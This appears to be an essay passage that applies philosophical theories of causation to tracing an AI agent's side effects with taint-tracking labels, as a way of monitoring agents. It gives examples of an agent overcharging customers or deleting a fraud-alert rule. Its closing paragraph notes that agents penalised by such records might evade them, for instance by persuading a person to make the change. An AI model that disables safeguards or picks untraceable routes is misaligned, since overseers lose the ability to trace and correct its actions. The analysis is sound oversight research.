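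In *A physical critique of physical causation*, Lupher (2009) objects that the conserved-quantity theory cannot account for static interactions. If a robot leans against a door while somebody pushes from the other side, the door stays still and its momentum does not change. By Dowe's definition there seems to be no exchange, although the robot is keeping a person shut in. A simulator's log would show the robot's force on the door, but that force would look much like the force of a table holding up a vase.

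Adding quasi-causation would cover these cases, but it would also bring back a baseline, which requires predicting what would otherwise have happened. According to the encyclopedia, Jonathan Schaffer objects that Dowe's theory describes causation only in the actual world, while these predictions concern causation in merely possible worlds. A simulator avoids this difficulty by applying the same physics to the actual and counterfactual cases, but it still has to simulate both.

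### Following data through software

Deleting a file moves some electric charge, but so does saving one, and the amount of charge doesn't measure what the user lost. The encyclopedia notes a similar problem for the sciences, since neither economics nor psychology has anything resembling a conservation law. Payments are a partial exception in software. A transfer between two accounts takes from one exactly what it adds to the other, so a ledger could record it much as a simulator records an impulse. Most data isn't conserved in this way, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

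One could invent a conserved quantity for software, but the philosopher John Norton warns, in a passage the encyclopedia quotes, that choosing quantities freely risks making the theory trivial. One could then tailor a quantity to make any process count as causal. It seems better to drop conservation and keep the idea of following something from place to place. One philosophical precedent is John Collier's 1999 theory, listed by García-Encinas, that causation is the transfer of information.

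Security engineers already follow data in this way, using a technique known as taint tracking. For an AI agent it could work as follows:

1. Label everything the agent writes.
2. Whenever a program reads labelled data and uses it to write something else, label the result too.
3. When a harmful change appears, check whether it has the label.

Suppose an agent changes a price in a spreadsheet, and a nightly program uses the spreadsheet to send invoices. The label passes from the price to the invoices, so the record links the agent to the overcharged customers. This would improve on the test of authorized writes in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, which counts only the agent's own step. But both attribute a deleted folder to the agent even if a cleanup script would have removed it that night.

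Labels have much the same problems as physical transfers. They can spread until nearly every file has one, much as nearly every object exchanges light with its neighbours. A label also shows only that data reached a program, not that the data affected what the program did. If the nightly program reads the whole spreadsheet, a corrected spelling in an unused column could put the agent's label on every invoice.

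Deleting something is like removing a barrier. If an agent deletes the rule that triggers a fraud alert, the alert program has no labelled data to read, and the fraudulent payment goes through without a label. Engineers could label the place where the rule used to be, but the payment system would also have to record that it had looked for an alert and found none. The trail of labels also usually ends when a person reads something and acts on it.

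A version of the how-cause test that changes when an action happens could fill some of these gaps. If the agent had deleted the folder a second earlier, the folder would have disappeared a second earlier, whereas rescheduling the script by a second would have changed nothing. But deleting the fraud rule a second earlier would not affect a payment made the following week, so this test would miss the same disabled safeguards as the physical version.

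The evidence for records of this kind comes from evaluation, not from training with a penalty. The authorized-write test shows that a log of tool calls can reveal unrequested changes in a sandbox that records everything. It does not show whether labels would remain informative across many programs, or how agents would behave if a penalty depended on them. Such a penalty would give an agent a reason to prefer methods that leave no label, such as persuading a person to make the change.
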